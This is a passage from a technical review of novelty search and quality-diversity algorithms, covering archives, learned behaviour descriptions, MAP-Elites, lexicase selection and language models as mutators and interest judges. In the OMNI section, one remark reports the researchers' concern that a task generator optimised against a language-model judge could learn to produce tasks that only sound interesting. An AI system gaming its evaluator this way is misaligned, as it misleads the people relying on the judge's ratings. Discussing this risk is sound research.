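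An experimenter can use the formula in reverse to estimate how many independent features would produce the spread she observes. She scales the features to the same range, then computes the squared distances between a few hundred varied candidates and the relative spread s of those squared distances. The number of features is roughly 1.4/s², so a spread of 59% corresponds to about four. This estimate does not show whether those four are relevant to any task, and candidates from the first few generations may behave too much alike to give a fair estimate.

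### Treating novelty as density

A novelty score doesn't need cells, and this turns out to matter in high dimensions. Lee, Palaparthi and colleagues (2023), in *Density Descent for Diversity Optimization*, point out that the score is a rough estimate of how sparsely earlier candidates occupy a region. They estimate the density directly:

density(y) = (1/(N × h)) × Σ K(distance(y, yᵢ)/h), summed over N stored behaviours

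K is a function that shrinks with distance, and h sets how far each stored behaviour's influence reaches. Their method, Density Descent Search, favours candidates where this density is low. They proved that if k includes every stored behaviour, ordinary novelty scores rank candidates exactly as this density does for one particular choice of K. They also proved a tighter limit on how much the density can change when one stored behaviour is replaced, which helps optimisers that adjust their steps gradually.

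One test uses ten features designed to be unrelated. Each genotype is a list of 100 numbers split into ten groups, and each feature is the sum of one group. Numbers between -5.12 and 5.12 count in full, but those outside that range contribute less the further out they are. Nearly all random candidates land near the middle of the feature space, because high and low numbers in a group cancel out. Reaching a corner requires all 100 numbers to be near 5.12 or -5.12.

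None of the searches in this test had a quality score to direct it. Over ten runs, novelty search and Density Descent Search both explored much faster than methods guided by which of 10,000 cells they had already visited. In ten dimensions, each cell is so large that most new candidates fall into one already visited, and the cells then don't show which candidates are closer to unexplored behaviours. A continuous score still distinguishes them. Density Descent Search covered more of the behaviour space than novelty search, but it is slow because it compares each candidate with the whole stored sample.

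### Novelty without an archive

Salehi and colleagues replaced the archive with two small neural networks, an idea they borrowed from research on curiosity. Both networks take a behaviour description as input. One has fixed random weights, so its output is arbitrary but never changes for a given behaviour. The other learns to copy that output for behaviours the search has met. The novelty of a behaviour b is the copying error:

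novelty(b) = ‖fixed(b) − trained(b)‖²

The error should be small for familiar behaviours and large for new ones. The program never looks up neighbours, so scoring doesn't slow down as the search goes on.

In a maze where two numbers described each behaviour, this method, BR-NS, eventually covered the whole floor in 20 runs, slightly more slowly than novelty search with an archive. It tended to jump from place to place instead of spreading outwards, because the random network doesn't preserve which behaviours are close together.

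The harder test used a four-legged robot in a larger maze, with its behaviour described by 16 positions, or 32 numbers. To check whether behaviours already explored would later count as novel again, the researchers rescored old populations using the novelty measure of later generations. With archives capped at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 entries, the novelty scores of old behaviours fell at first, then began to rise again. With BR-NS, the scores mostly stayed low, and scoring took about a quarter of the time needed with the largest archive.

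BR-NS did not explore more widely, though. It reached about 40 of the 135,000 cells in a grid built from six numbers that summarise the shape of a route, while the method with the largest archive reached nearly 70. Each method was run only three times, and selection also rewarded the robot for visiting three marked areas. The main reasons to use BR-NS are therefore speed and memory.

This approach also depends on the trained network retaining what it has learned. In each generation, the program trains the network only on the latest behaviours, so the network could forget earlier ones. A year later, Salehi discussed a similar use of such networks and named this kind of forgetting as an obstacle to overcome first.

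### Distance along the reachable surface

When behaviours lie on a thin surface inside a larger space, a straight line between two of them may pass through behaviours that are impossible. The geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path that stays on the surface. Salehi shows how this differs from straight-line distance with an artificial problem in which every behaviour lies on a flat spiral with 15 turns. Neighbouring turns are about 0.06 apart, but the outermost turn is almost 6 long, so the search may have to travel far along the spiral between two points that are close in a straight line.

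Salehi ran 20 searches without an archive for each combination of two distance measures and two encodings. In the first encoding, mutations of equal size moved a candidate equally far along the spiral, while in the second they moved it farther when it was near the outside. The searches covered the whole spiral only when they used the first encoding with geodesic distance. With the other three combinations, they drifted towards the outer turns and underexplored the centre.

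An archive could make up for this only if it was large. With straight-line distance and the uneven encoding, archives of 50, 100 and 200 entries failed. The search succeeded consistently only with more than 1,000 entries, and a run with 3,000 covered the spiral. With no limit on the archive, the population moved outwards until the outer turns were crowded, turned back towards the centre, and kept swinging in and out by shrinking amounts. In this case the archive helped by sending the search back to areas it had already explored.

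These sizes apply to one curve in a plane and shouldn't be assumed to suit other problems. Lehman and Stanley's hard maze needed only 250 entries, but a surface with more dimensions has more room to fill, so an archive limit that works in a simple maze could be far too low. Measuring geodesic distance requires knowing the shape of the reachable surface, which Salehi considers impractical to learn for real problems. Raising the archive limit is more realistic.

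### Descriptions learned by compression

Instead of measuring distance in a large space, a program can learn a smaller one. AURORA, which *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021) describes, alternates between searching and learning:

1. Search for a while, using the current short description to judge which behaviours are different, and save each robot's full sensor record.
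2. Train an encoder on the saved records. This is often an autoencoder, a network that squeezes a record into a few numbers and tries to rebuild the record from them.
3. Use the new encoder to recompute the description of every stored robot, then return to the search.

The intervals between training phases get longer as the run goes on. Distances from the old encoder can't be compared with distances from the new one, so they have to be recomputed, and the experimenter has to keep the raw records to do this.

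If a few numbers capture most of the variation in behaviour, compression can make distances much less uniform and the archive much less sparse. But it keeps the features that vary most, which may not be the ones that matter. Suppose a robot's records contain the swing of its arm and the pressure of its grip, and the swing has 100 times the variance. If the encoder can keep only one number, it will keep the swing, which accounts for 99% of the variation. The search will then collect a wide range of arm movements but fail to distinguish a robot holding a cup from one that has dropped it.

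Later work changes the data being compressed. *Discovering Unsupervised Behaviours from Full-State Trajectories* (2022) applies AURORA to complete records of a robot's state. *AutoQD* (2025) argues that an encoder trained on states is only assumed to reflect how an agent behaves. It instead takes how often the agent encounters each situation and what it does there, and reduces that to a few numbers. Neither change specifies which differences are useful. *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2022) guides the search towards relevant abilities, so someone has to supply a source of relevance.

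Learned descriptions can be good enough. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) reports that AURORA, which learns its descriptions, performed only very slightly worse than MAP-Elites, which used hand-made ones. In one walking task, adding AURORA's learned descriptions to a stronger search method also helped robots adapt to changes in gravity. However, these searches also selected for quality. The largest differences between records of a simulated walker are also probably relevant, because they have a lot to do with how the robot moves. If the records came from a camera pointed at a flickering screen, the largest differences might come from the flicker instead.

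### How smoothly genotypes map to behaviours

All these remedies change how a program compares behaviours after they have happened. Whether the search can produce a new behaviour also depends on what mutation does. *Selection-Expansion* (Chenu, Perrin-Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) studied this by comparing novelty search with goal exploration, which picks a random point in behaviour space, finds the known candidate that came closest to it, and mutates that candidate.

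In the first task, a robot arm throws a ball and the behaviour is where the ball lands. The network controls the arm for a single time step and there are no obstacles, so a small mutation moves the landing point slightly. Goal exploration quickly found the limits of the arm's reach, while novelty search spent many generations filling in the middle of the reachable area.

The order changed in a maze. Novelty search explored the whole maze in about 2,500 generations, by which time goal exploration had reached about 90% of it. Both did better than random search. The network acts 50 times in a row in the maze, so small differences add up, and a robot that clips the end of a wall finishes far from one that just misses it. The farther into the maze a robot got, the farther its offspring landed from where it finished, often because the first wall stopped them. Novelty search discards those offspring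 as unoriginal, but goal exploration keeps them and continues to choose them as parents.

Both tasks used only two numbers to describe behaviour, so a rough mapping can make exploration difficult even when distances and archives work well. In high dimensions, goal exploration has the further problem that most random targets would be impossible, like the routes that jump across the arena. In novelty search, the distance between offspring and their parents should be checked more than once, because a mutation size that looks right for less advanced candidates may be too large for the most advanced ones.

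Another option is to change what the search varies. In *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026), a pre-trained model turns a list of 50 numbers into a behaviour, and the search varies that list instead of about 20,000 network weights. This worked only modestly better on easy walking tasks. But on a maze task for a four-legged robot and a task with a cube, searching the weights directly failed almost completely, while the new method still performed well. Pre-training gave the model information that the raw weights lacked, but that can't fully explain the result, since other methods that combined pre-training with a search over compressed behaviours also performed worse than the new method.

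### Recent results in up to 50 dimensions

The strongest recent results come from quality-diversity search, which looks for many different behaviours that are each as good as possible by a stated score. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, do without cells. Their algorithm, SQUAD, adjusts a whole population at once to maximise

Σ fᵢ − Σ √(fᵢ × fⱼ) × exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖²/γ²)

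where fᵢ is a candidate's quality, bᵢ is its behaviour description, and the second sum runs over all pairs. The first part rewards quality and the second pushes similar candidates apart. Two candidates of quality 1 that behave identically are worth 1 together, so the duplicate adds nothing. At a distance of γ they are worth 1.63, and far apart they are worth 2.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis added a quality score to the task with sums of groups and tested SQUAD on it with 4, 8 and 16 features, using ten runs each. With four features, two competing methods that used 10,000 cells did slightly better. SQUAD overtook them as the number of features grew, and with 16 it had the best average on both overall measures, though on one of them its lead over one competing method was not statistically significant.

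A modern variant of novelty search did much worse than SQUAD, which had the advantage of calculating how a small change to each number in the genotype would alter both quality and behaviour. This calculation is possible for a formula or an image generator, but not usually for a robot that bumps into walls.

The choice of diversity measure also affects which method scores higher. In a task that rebuilds a picture from coloured circles, with five behaviour features, SQUAD produced the equivalent of 5.5 distinct groups of pictures, while its closest rival produced 3.9. The rival had slightly higher coverage, 5.9% compared with SQUAD's 5.7%, because its many pictures were packed densely into a smaller region.

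Tjanaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces*, need no such derivatives. They build on CMA-MAE, a method that gives each candidate an improvement score:

improvement = quality − discount

The discount rises in places the search has already visited. If every candidate has a quality of 1, the discount starts at 0, and each visit closes a tenth of the gap between them, a new place is worth 1, then 0.9, then 0.81. CMA-MAE stores one discount per cell. In a ten-dimensional test, the 540 candidates it produced per round eventually landed in only about 30 different cells, so the discounts hardly distinguished them. Discount Model Search replaces the stored values with a neural network whose discount varies smoothly. The network tended to give high discounts to places the search had not visited, so Discount Model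 Search also trains it on the centres of empty cells, where the discount should be at its minimum.

The table gives average coverage of 10,000 cells over 20 runs, again on the task with sums of groups.

| Method | 2 features, constant quality | 10 features, constant quality | 10 features, varying quality | 20 features, varying quality | 50 features, varying quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount Model Search | 79.0% | 79.8% | 89.2% | 96.0% | 87.0% |
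| Density Descent Search | 69.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% | 84.3% | 74.3% |
| CMA-MAE | 56.8% | 15.6% | 7.0% | 9.1% | 24.2% |
| MAP-Elites | 43.3% | 1.3% | 2.4% | 35.6% | 40.9% |

In the columns where quality is constant, nothing directs the search towards better candidates, so they show that undirected search can keep spreading in ten dimensions. But the behaviours here are sums of numbers, and covering them is of no use. The other columns, like all of SQUAD's tests, also have a quality score to raise, though Density Descent Search ignores it. These results show that coverage can scale, which is an advance, but they don't show that undirected search finds useful behaviours in large spaces.

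High coverage also means less as the number of dimensions increases. Splitting each of 50 features into "low" and "high" gives more than 10¹⁵ combinations, and 10,000 cells can hold examples of at most about one in 100 billion of them. The 50-feature version is also easier because each feature is the sum of two numbers instead of ten, so candidates cluster less around the middle.

Tjanaka and colleagues also used whole images as behaviour descriptions and centred each cell on an example image. In one task, the program arranged triangles to resemble 1,000 handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, yet all four methods they could run, even plain MAP-Elites, covered more than 98% of the cells. The digits look fairly similar, so small changes could turn one into another.

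In another task, the algorithms had to generate pictures of hikers to match 10,000 landscapes, with 196,608 numbers per image. Discount Model Search covered 3.8% of the cells, while the two versions of MAP-Elites averaged 5.1% and 7.5%. Both versions scored lower on quality despite their higher coverage, because they fed the image generator inputs far outside the range it had learned from, which the quality score penalised heavily.

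## Adding direction when the search gets lost

When a novelty search gets lost, its novelty scores can stay high and its archive can keep growing, even though nothing in the archive is relevant to a task. A search that was slowly approaching something useful would produce the same numbers, so the experimenter has to look at the behaviours themselves.

Novelty search did badly on the charging task, in which five robots share one station, when the behaviour description included the robots' speed and their distance from the station. Gomes and colleagues sorted everything the search had found into a map of typical behaviours and shaded each region by how many candidates fell there. Only one region contained behaviours that often kept the whole swarm alive, and it was among the least explored, since changing a robot's speed is much easier than keeping a swarm alive.

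The map was informative only because it included the number of survivors as a feature. Someone with no task in mind can still record a few things that almost any later task would depend on, such as whether the robot stays upright or runs out of power. If thousands of new behaviours leave all of them unchanged, the search is probably lost.

The search may also just be slow, since scores in these runs were still rising when they ended after 400 generations. The longer description also led more often to robots that wait almost motionless near the station until their energy runs low. Gomes and colleagues consider this one of the most interesting solutions, but it was indistinguishable from others under the shorter description. Adding direction therefore risks losing some of the variety that made novelty search attractive.

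### Minimal criteria

The lightest addition is a minimal criterion, a pass-or-fail condition that a candidate must meet before its novelty counts. Lehman and Stanley proposed it in 2010. Only the scoring step changes:

score = novelty if the candidate meets the criterion, and 0 otherwise

The criterion excludes some behaviours without ranking the rest. In the maze with two walls removed, an experimenter could require robots to finish inside the original boundary. A robot that drove out into the open would then score nothing, but the criterion would not favour any spot inside the maze over another. In some fields the criterion is obvious. For example, a new game level is worthless if nobody can finish it.

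Lehman and Stanley tried the method on two maze tasks. Gomes and colleagues report that it found solutions more consistently than either plain novelty search or goal-directed search. They also point out that if no starting candidate meets the criterion, every score is zero and selection is random until a mutation produces one that does. The charging task would have this problem if the criterion were that at least one robot survives, because almost no random controller achieves that. The usual remedy is to run another search first to evolve a starting candidate that meets the criterion.

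A strict criterion also causes problems later in the search. If nine in ten offspring of passing parents fail, the search wastes those evaluations. The criterion may also discard stepping stones. For example, requiring all five robots to survive would eliminate a controller whose robots can find the station but don't yet leave it for others.

Gomes and colleagues addressed this with a criterion that starts so low that everyone passes and then tightens:

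new criterion = old criterion + S × max(0, v − old criterion)

Here v is the median objective score in the current population, and S, set to 0.25, controls how fast the criterion rises toward v. If the criterion starts at 0 and the median stays at 0.2, the criterion rises to 0.05, then 0.088, then 0.116. The criterion never falls, even if the median does.

This version needs an objective score, but uses it only to exclude candidates and ranks the rest by novelty. Deception can still be a problem. In Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, the search would exclude robots on the route to the goal if the minimum score rose above their low scores before any of them got through.

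### Mixing novelty with the objective score

A weighted sum gives the objective more influence, because a higher score now always helps. The program first rescales both scores so that the lowest in the population is 0 and the highest is 1. Then

score = (1 − ρ) × objective + ρ × novelty

Suppose robot A has an objective score of 0.9 and a novelty score of 0.1, while robot B has 0.2 and 0.8. With ρ = 0.75, A's combined score is 0.30 and B's is 0.65. With ρ = 0.25, A's is 0.70 and B's is 0.35. The choice of ρ can therefore reverse the ranking, and experimenters usually have to find a good value by trial and error. Rescaling also means that one extremely unusual robot can push the other robots' novelty scores close to 0, so that their ranking depends almost entirely on the objective.

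Gomes and colleagues tested the weighted sum, with ρ = 0.75, and the tightening criterion on the charging task, with 30 runs of each. When the description contained only survivors and energy, both methods scored about as well as pure novelty search. When it also contained speed and distance, both scored significantly higher. In this task, they still found the same broad range of behaviours as pure novelty search, but a smaller share of the swarms they produced died. Gomes and colleagues had tried three values of each method's main setting, and someone with a new task would need to allow for the extra runs such trials require.

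Two-objective selection removes the need to choose a weight. It discards a candidate only if another is at least as good on both novelty and the objective, and better on one. Robots A and B would both survive, while a robot with 0.1 on each would not. The most novel candidate always survives, however useless it is, so this rule limits aimless exploration less than a minimal criterion does. When Jean-Baptiste Mouret tried it on a deceptive maze in 2011, it did only marginally better than pure novelty search. That maze may have left little room for improvement, since mazes suit novelty search.

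### Novelty alone against mixtures

Edoardo Conti, Vashisht Madhavan and colleagues made a more demanding comparison in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using much larger networks than earlier novelty searches had. Their algorithm moves a network's weights towards the random variations that scored well:

new weights = old weights + α/(n × σ) × Σ scoreᵢ × εᵢ

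where εᵢ is the i-th of n random variations, σ is the size of the variations and α is the size of the step. They compared four scores:

- reward alone
- novelty alone
- an equal mixture, which averages a variation's rank on reward and its rank on novelty
- an adaptive mixture, w × reward + (1 − w) × novelty, in which w starts at 1, falls when progress stalls and rises when it resumes

Each run returned the network that had earned the most reward at any point, so even the search for novelty alone used the reward to pick its final result.

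The humanoid's behaviour description was only its final position. On open ground, the humanoid consistently learned to walk with novelty alone, even though the reward also counted things that final position leaves out, such as energy use. Novelty alone still earned less reward than training on reward alone, especially early on. The adaptive mixture of novelty and reward did about as well as reward alone.

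With a trap in front of the starting point, novelty alone avoided getting stuck but made slow progress. The equal mixture did better, and the adaptive mixture did best, although it got stuck in the trap at first and escaped only as the weight on novelty grew. The searches that used novelty also trained five networks at once, which may explain part of their success, because some networks could explore around the trap while others were stuck in it. Conti and colleagues did not separate this effect from the effect of novelty.

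They also tested 12 Atari games, with five runs per method. They described behaviour by recording the console's memory at every time step. This memory holds 128 numbers, including the positions of the player and the enemies. The table gives median scores for six of the games. In preliminary tests, search guided by reward alone had got stuck in the first three.

| Game | Reward alone | Novelty alone | Equal mixture | Adaptive mixture |
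|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 960 | 1,045 | 2,330 | 960 |
| Frostbite | 367 | 250 | 2,979 | 3,785 |
| Q*Bert | 1,075 | 1,234 | 1,400 | 1,350 |
| Alien | 3,284 | 1,125 | 2,186 | 4,846 |
| Zaxxon | 9,885 | 1,762 | 6,723 | 7,303 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the 12 games, novelty alone scored higher than reward alone in two, lower in nine and the same in one. The equal mixture scored higher than novelty alone in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where all four methods scored zero. The equal mixture beat reward alone only in the five games where reward alone had got stuck, and it did so in all five. The adaptive mixture beat reward alone in eight games.

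Seaquest shows why the mixture helped. The player controls a submarine that needs air. With reward alone, the agent settled on diving to the bottom and shooting fish until the air ran out, because surfacing means giving up points for a while. With novelty alone, it learned to surface in all five runs but gained little from it, since nothing encouraged it to shoot well. With an equal mixture of the two, it learned both to surface and to shoot well.

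The adaptive mixture failed in Seaquest because it adjusted too slowly. It could change the weight on reward, w, by only 0.05 every 50 generations, so w was still at least 0.8 after 200 generations. When Conti and colleagues let it adjust every 10 generations, it matched the equal mixture.

The distance measure added up differences over all time steps, so long games tended to count as more novel than short ones. This can also make a search for novelty alone drift, because lasting longer raises the score in some Atari games but in others makes no difference or goes with lower scores.

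### Competing only with similar candidates

A mixture still compares every candidate on one overall objective, which is a problem when the aim is a varied collection. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Evolving A Diversity Of Creatures Through Novelty Search And Local Competition*, wanted a single run to produce many kinds of well-adapted virtual creatures, but such runs tend to converge on whichever body type is easiest to exploit.

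Their solution was an early form of quality-diversity search. The program finds each creature's 15 nearest neighbours in behaviour space and gives the creature two scores. One is the usual novelty score. The other compares the creature's performance with its neighbours', for example by counting how many of them it beats. Selection treats the two scores as separate objectives.

Suppose a small crawler moves at speed 2 and beats 14 of its 15 neighbours, while a long-legged runner moves at speed 10 but beats only three of its own. Ranking by speed would eliminate the crawler. Local competition scores each by the number of neighbours it beats, so the crawler scores 14 and the runner scores 3.

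Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, point out two complications. Early in a run, when the program has found few creatures, a creature's 15 nearest neighbours may not be similar to it at all. Creatures also compete on their local scores across the whole population, so the search concentrates where creatures are furthest ahead of their neighbours, and these places keep changing.

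### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune's own method, MAP-Elites, replaces neighbours with fixed cells:

1. Choose a quality score and a few features of interest, and divide the range of each feature into intervals, so that the feature space becomes a grid of cells.
2. Generate some random candidates and put each in the cell that matches its features, keeping only the best in each cell.
3. Pick a filled cell at random and mutate a copy of its occupant.
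4. Measure the offspring's quality and features.
5. Put the offspring in its cell if the cell is empty or its quality is higher than the occupant's, and discard it otherwise.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the budget runs out.

MAP-Elites might, for example, sort robots into cells by height and weight and use speed as the quality score. A slow robot in the "tall and heavy" cell then stays until a faster tall and heavy robot appears, however fast the light robots are. It is also as likely as any other robot in the grid to become a parent. The quality score decides which candidate occupies a cell but doesn't affect which occupants become parents. If every candidate had the same quality, MAP-Elites would just spread into empty cells.

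Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that took eight pixels as input and had to report whether a particular kind of pattern was present on both the left and the right. Quality was the share of correct answers over all 256 possible inputs. The features were the network's total connection cost and its modularity (how far it divides into separate parts). Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites covered more cells and found better networks in them than goal-directed search, random sampling or novelty search with local competition. It also found the best single network, even though goal-directed search optimised only for quality.

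Mouret and Clune describe these results as preliminary, and they could not explain why random sampling covered more cells than novelty search with local competition. The experiment also did not include novelty search without a quality score, so it doesn't measure the effect of adding one.

Most parent networks came from the same part of the map as their offspring, and in the sample that Mouret and Clune checked, none came from more than halfway across the map. But when they traced the full ancestry of four good networks, the lines often passed through many regions, so a search confined to the final region would have missed those routes.

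### A proof that keeping worse candidates can help

Qian, Xue and Wang (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, proved that MAP-Elites can find a better single solution than a standard evolutionary algorithm. In their comparison, the standard algorithm kept as many candidates as MAP-Elites had cells, mutated a random one, and replaced the worst candidate if the offspring scored higher. MAP-Elites differed only in that an offspring competed with the occupant of its own cell.

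They studied two classes of problem. One is to pick at most k of n items to maximise their total value, when extra items never reduce that value but add less and less to it. The other, set cover, is to choose from n sets a collection that together contains all m elements at the lowest total cost, where w_max and w_min are the highest and lowest costs of a single set.

| | Picking at most k items | Set cover |
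|---|---|---|
| What defines a cell | number of items picked | number of elements covered |
| MAP-Elites guarantees | at least 1 − 1/e (63%) of the best value | at most ln m + 1 times the lowest cost |
| Expected evaluations for MAP-Elites | O(n²(log n + k)) | O(mn(m + log n + log(w_max/w_min))) |
| Standard algorithm, in the worst case | exponential time to get much above half the best value | exponential time to get below 2^(m+1)/m times the lowest cost |

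The O notation leaves out constant factors. Under standard assumptions, both guarantees are essentially the best any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve. Qian and colleagues also extended the first guarantee to values that follow diminishing returns only approximately. The 63% then becomes 1 − e^(−γ), where γ is 1 for exact diminishing returns and smaller the further the values depart from them.

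The proof for picking items has two stages. In the first, MAP-Elites works down to the empty set. Removing an item from the smallest set found so far always leads to a cell that has not been filled yet, so MAP-Elites keeps the result whatever its value. This stage takes O(n² log n) evaluations on average.

It then builds up again. From any set with fewer than k items, adding the right item closes at least 1/k of the gap to the best possible value. After j such additions, the set is worth at least

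1 − (1 − 1/k)^j

of the best value. With k = 3, that is 33%, then 56%, then 70%. Each addition takes at most about e × n² evaluations on average.

An invented example shows why a search may need to pass through worse solutions. Suppose there are 105 hubs and 195 villages, with a road from every hub to every village, and 105 inspectors who can each watch all the roads at one place. Putting the inspectors at the hubs covers all 20,475 roads, while putting them in 105 of the villages covers 11,025, or 54%. Moving one inspector from a village to a hub reduces the total to 11,011, and the total doesn't exceed 11,025 until the 16th such move. A search that accepts only improvements would have to make all 16 moves at once.

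MAP-Elites can avoid the trap because it keeps the best solution for each number of inspectors in a separate cell. A single inspector at a hub covers only 195 roads, far fewer than the trap's 11,025, so the standard algorithm would discard that solution. MAP-Elites keeps it because it is the best solution with one inspector. The best solution with two inspectors has both at hubs, and so on up to 105 inspectors. The small sets are stepping stones to the larger ones, even though each is worse than the trap.

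The exponential result for the standard algorithm is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the proof relies on an extremely unlikely start, with one candidate already in the trap and all the others over the size limit. Such runs last so long that they make the average enormous. A typical run would fail because a random start would choose about 150 of the 300 places, and every set above the limit of 105 scores −1, so the algorithm gets no guidance towards smaller sets. A penalty that grew with the number of extra places would provide that guidance. Most runs would then probably miss the trap, because a random set of 105 places includes about 37 hubs, and from there each move to a hub already increases the total.

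The set-cover trap is harder to avoid. Suppose one large set contains all ten elements and costs 2,048, while ten small sets contain one element each and cost 1. About half of all random collections include the large set. These cover everything, so they outrank every partial cover and soon fill the population. The search then lowers the cost by dropping small sets until only the large set is left. Reaching the ten small sets from there requires changing all 11 choices in one mutation, which has a chance of about one in 285 billion. MAP-Elites instead keeps the lowest-cost way of covering one element, two elements and so on up to ten.

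In both proofs, MAP-Elites follows the steps of well-known greedy algorithms because its cells are defined by the same quantity those algorithms increase at each step. Someone who knew enough to choose these cells could have run the greedy algorithm directly. The proofs also need the quality score, because without it the cell for one inspector would be as likely to keep a village as a hub. The proofs therefore support preserving candidates that are worse overall, but not ignoring the objective.

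### Splitting the objective instead of dropping it

In *Objectives Are All You Need*, Ryan Boldi, Li Ding and Lee Spector kept only the objective and split it into 4, 16 or 64 parts. One of their tasks was the knight's tour, in which a knight must visit every square of a 64-square chessboard exactly once. The score is the number of squares it visits before breaking a rule. This score is deceptive because a tour of 63 squares may have almost nothing in common with a complete one.

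With 64 objectives, each square counts separately. Lexicase selection goes through the squares in random order and, at each one, drops the tours that miss it, unless all the remaining tours do. If a short tour is the only one to reach some awkward corner, it becomes the parent whenever that corner comes first, which happens one time in 64.

Over ten runs, lexicase selection with 16 or 64 objectives found longer knight's tours than MAP-Elites, which used the knight's last square as its feature. For a robot in a deceptive maze, Boldi, Ding and Spector divided progress towards the goal according to where in the maze it happened. Every divided version reached the goal faster than MAP-Elites, and only the undivided objective failed to reach it.

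Splitting the reward by location resembles using a behaviour description, since it preserves robots that do well in different places. The researchers therefore also split the reward by time, with a separate total for each stage of the run. In the deceptive maze, this worked about as well as splitting by location, even though it used no information about location.

They also tried a maze in which the aim was to reach as many places as possible while using little energy. The usual measure is the QD-score, the sum of the quality scores of the best candidate in each filled cell. According to the paper's abstract, quality-diversity methods generally explore better on tasks like this. That was true when the objective was split by time. But when it was split by location into 64 objectives, lexicase selection achieved a higher QD-score than MAP-Elites, which is designed to raise that score. How well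 a search with a split objective explores therefore depends on whether the split matches the kind of variety the experimenter wants, much as novelty search depends on its behaviour description.

These results undermine part of the case for novelty search. Lehman and Stanley concluded that "some problems are best solved by methods that ignore the objective", and their experiments showed that a single overall score can mislead a search badly. But Boldi, Ding and Spector overcame deception using only the objective, so deception alone is not a reason to drop it. The damage seems to come from adding everything into one total and discarding whatever has a low total. Boldi, Ding and Spector did not run pure novelty search, so their experiments don't show whether it would do better than their method.

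The distinction between dropping an objective and multiplying it is also less sharp than it looks. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization*, turn quality-diversity search into a problem with as many as 10,000 objectives, one for each target behaviour. A candidate's score on a target is

quality × exp(−(distance to the target)²/γ²)

so a candidate of quality 1 scores 1 on its own behaviour and 0.37 on a target at distance γ. The program looks for a small group of candidates that together do well on all the targets. This performed about as well as the best existing quality-diversity methods. Spreading out over a behaviour space can thus be a way of pursuing many objectives at once, provided that there is a quality score to multiply.

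An objective can be split only if it has parts. A knight's tour can be given partial credit for each square visited, and a maze robot makes progress at every step. If the only result is whether a device works, there is nothing to split, but novelty search can still be used because it needs only a record of what the device did.

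## Using language models to propose candidates and judge novelty

A novelty search over computer programs would waste most of its effort if it mutated them at random, because changing a few characters usually stops a program from running. Given the parent program, a large language model (LLM) can write a changed version instead. Its changes tend to make sense because it was trained on vast amounts of human code and text. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) begins its account of such methods with Evolution through Large Models, a 2022 proposal by Lehman, Stanley and others that uses an LLM to mutate programs.

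Using a language model to propose candidates helps with the problem of endless programs that are new but worthless. Programs have nothing like the walls of a maze to limit how they can differ, but the model's training has a similar effect by making nonsense unlikely. The training may also make things that nobody has written about unlikely, and those could include the discoveries that a search without an objective is meant to reach.

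A language model can also do part of the selection, which Picbreeder left to people. A program can describe a candidate in words and ask the model whether that candidate is interestingly different from those already in the archive.

### Whether the search is still undirected

A search that keeps whatever a language model rates as interesting can still count as undirected, because it needs no task score. But it isn't neutral, because people write about what they find useful or surprising, and a model trained on their writing learns those preferences. A behaviour description can already contain hidden knowledge of one task. A language model adds much broader information about what people value, which is harder to inspect than a list of coordinates.

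A language model's prior knowledge is an advantage for someone who just wants useful behaviours, but it makes a success harder to interpret, because either that knowledge or the search for novelty could be responsible. The best evidence comes from ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system and measure how much performance drops. Many of these systems also select candidates by task score, so they are guided by an objective regardless of what the language model contributes.

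### Rating which tasks are worth learning

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, used a language model to choose what a reinforcement-learning agent should practise next. An existing method favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing:

learning progress = |p_recent − p_gradual|

Here p_recent is a moving average of the success rate and p_gradual is a slower one, both adjusted to give more weight to tasks the agent rarely completes. The weakness of this method is that an agent can make progress forever on trivial variations, such as learning to collect one piece of wood, then two, then three.

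The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues treated 15 of the game's tasks as interesting. They added 90 "boring" tasks, such as collecting more of the same item, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. They gave GPT-3 a few examples and a list of what the agent could already do, and asked which other tasks people would find interesting. The program then multiplied the practice weight of the tasks GPT-3 did not choose by 0.001. If all 105 learnable tasks showed equal progress and GPT-3 sorted them correctly, the interesting ones would rise from 14% of the practice to 99%.

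They repeated the comparison in BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, and in a simulated kitchen where GPT-4 invented the tasks. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs.

| | Random choice of tasks | Learning progress only | Learning progress and interest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
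| Kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter and BabyAI, the middle column shows results with only the interest rating removed, and performance is much worse. But in the kitchen comparison, the program without GPT-4's suggestions added random tasks, such as breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink and slicing bread. These tasks were often too hard, so the difference in results reflects difficulty as well as interest.

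The Crafter result is also narrower than it looks, because the researchers used a simple rule to decide which tasks were boring. When they replaced GPT-3 with a judge that had the right answers, the agent did hardly any better. GPT-3 could therefore recognise repetition, and the method still worked when the boring tasks were combinations of other tasks or the same task in different words. This is useful because a numerical distance may not show that "gather wood" means "collect wood". But the experiment did not test whether a language model can recognise a stepping stone whose value nobody knows yet.

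Zhang and colleagues expect any such judge to fail if a search optimises against it for long enough. A task generator trained to get high interest ratings might learn to produce tasks that only sound interesting. They suggest updating the judge with human feedback.

### Inventing the tasks as well

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had language models invent tasks for a simulated robot and write the code for each one, including its reward. The program repeats these steps:

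1. Pick a task from the archive at random and retrieve similar ones, both solved and failed.
2. Ask a language model for a new task that is interesting and neither too easy nor too hard.
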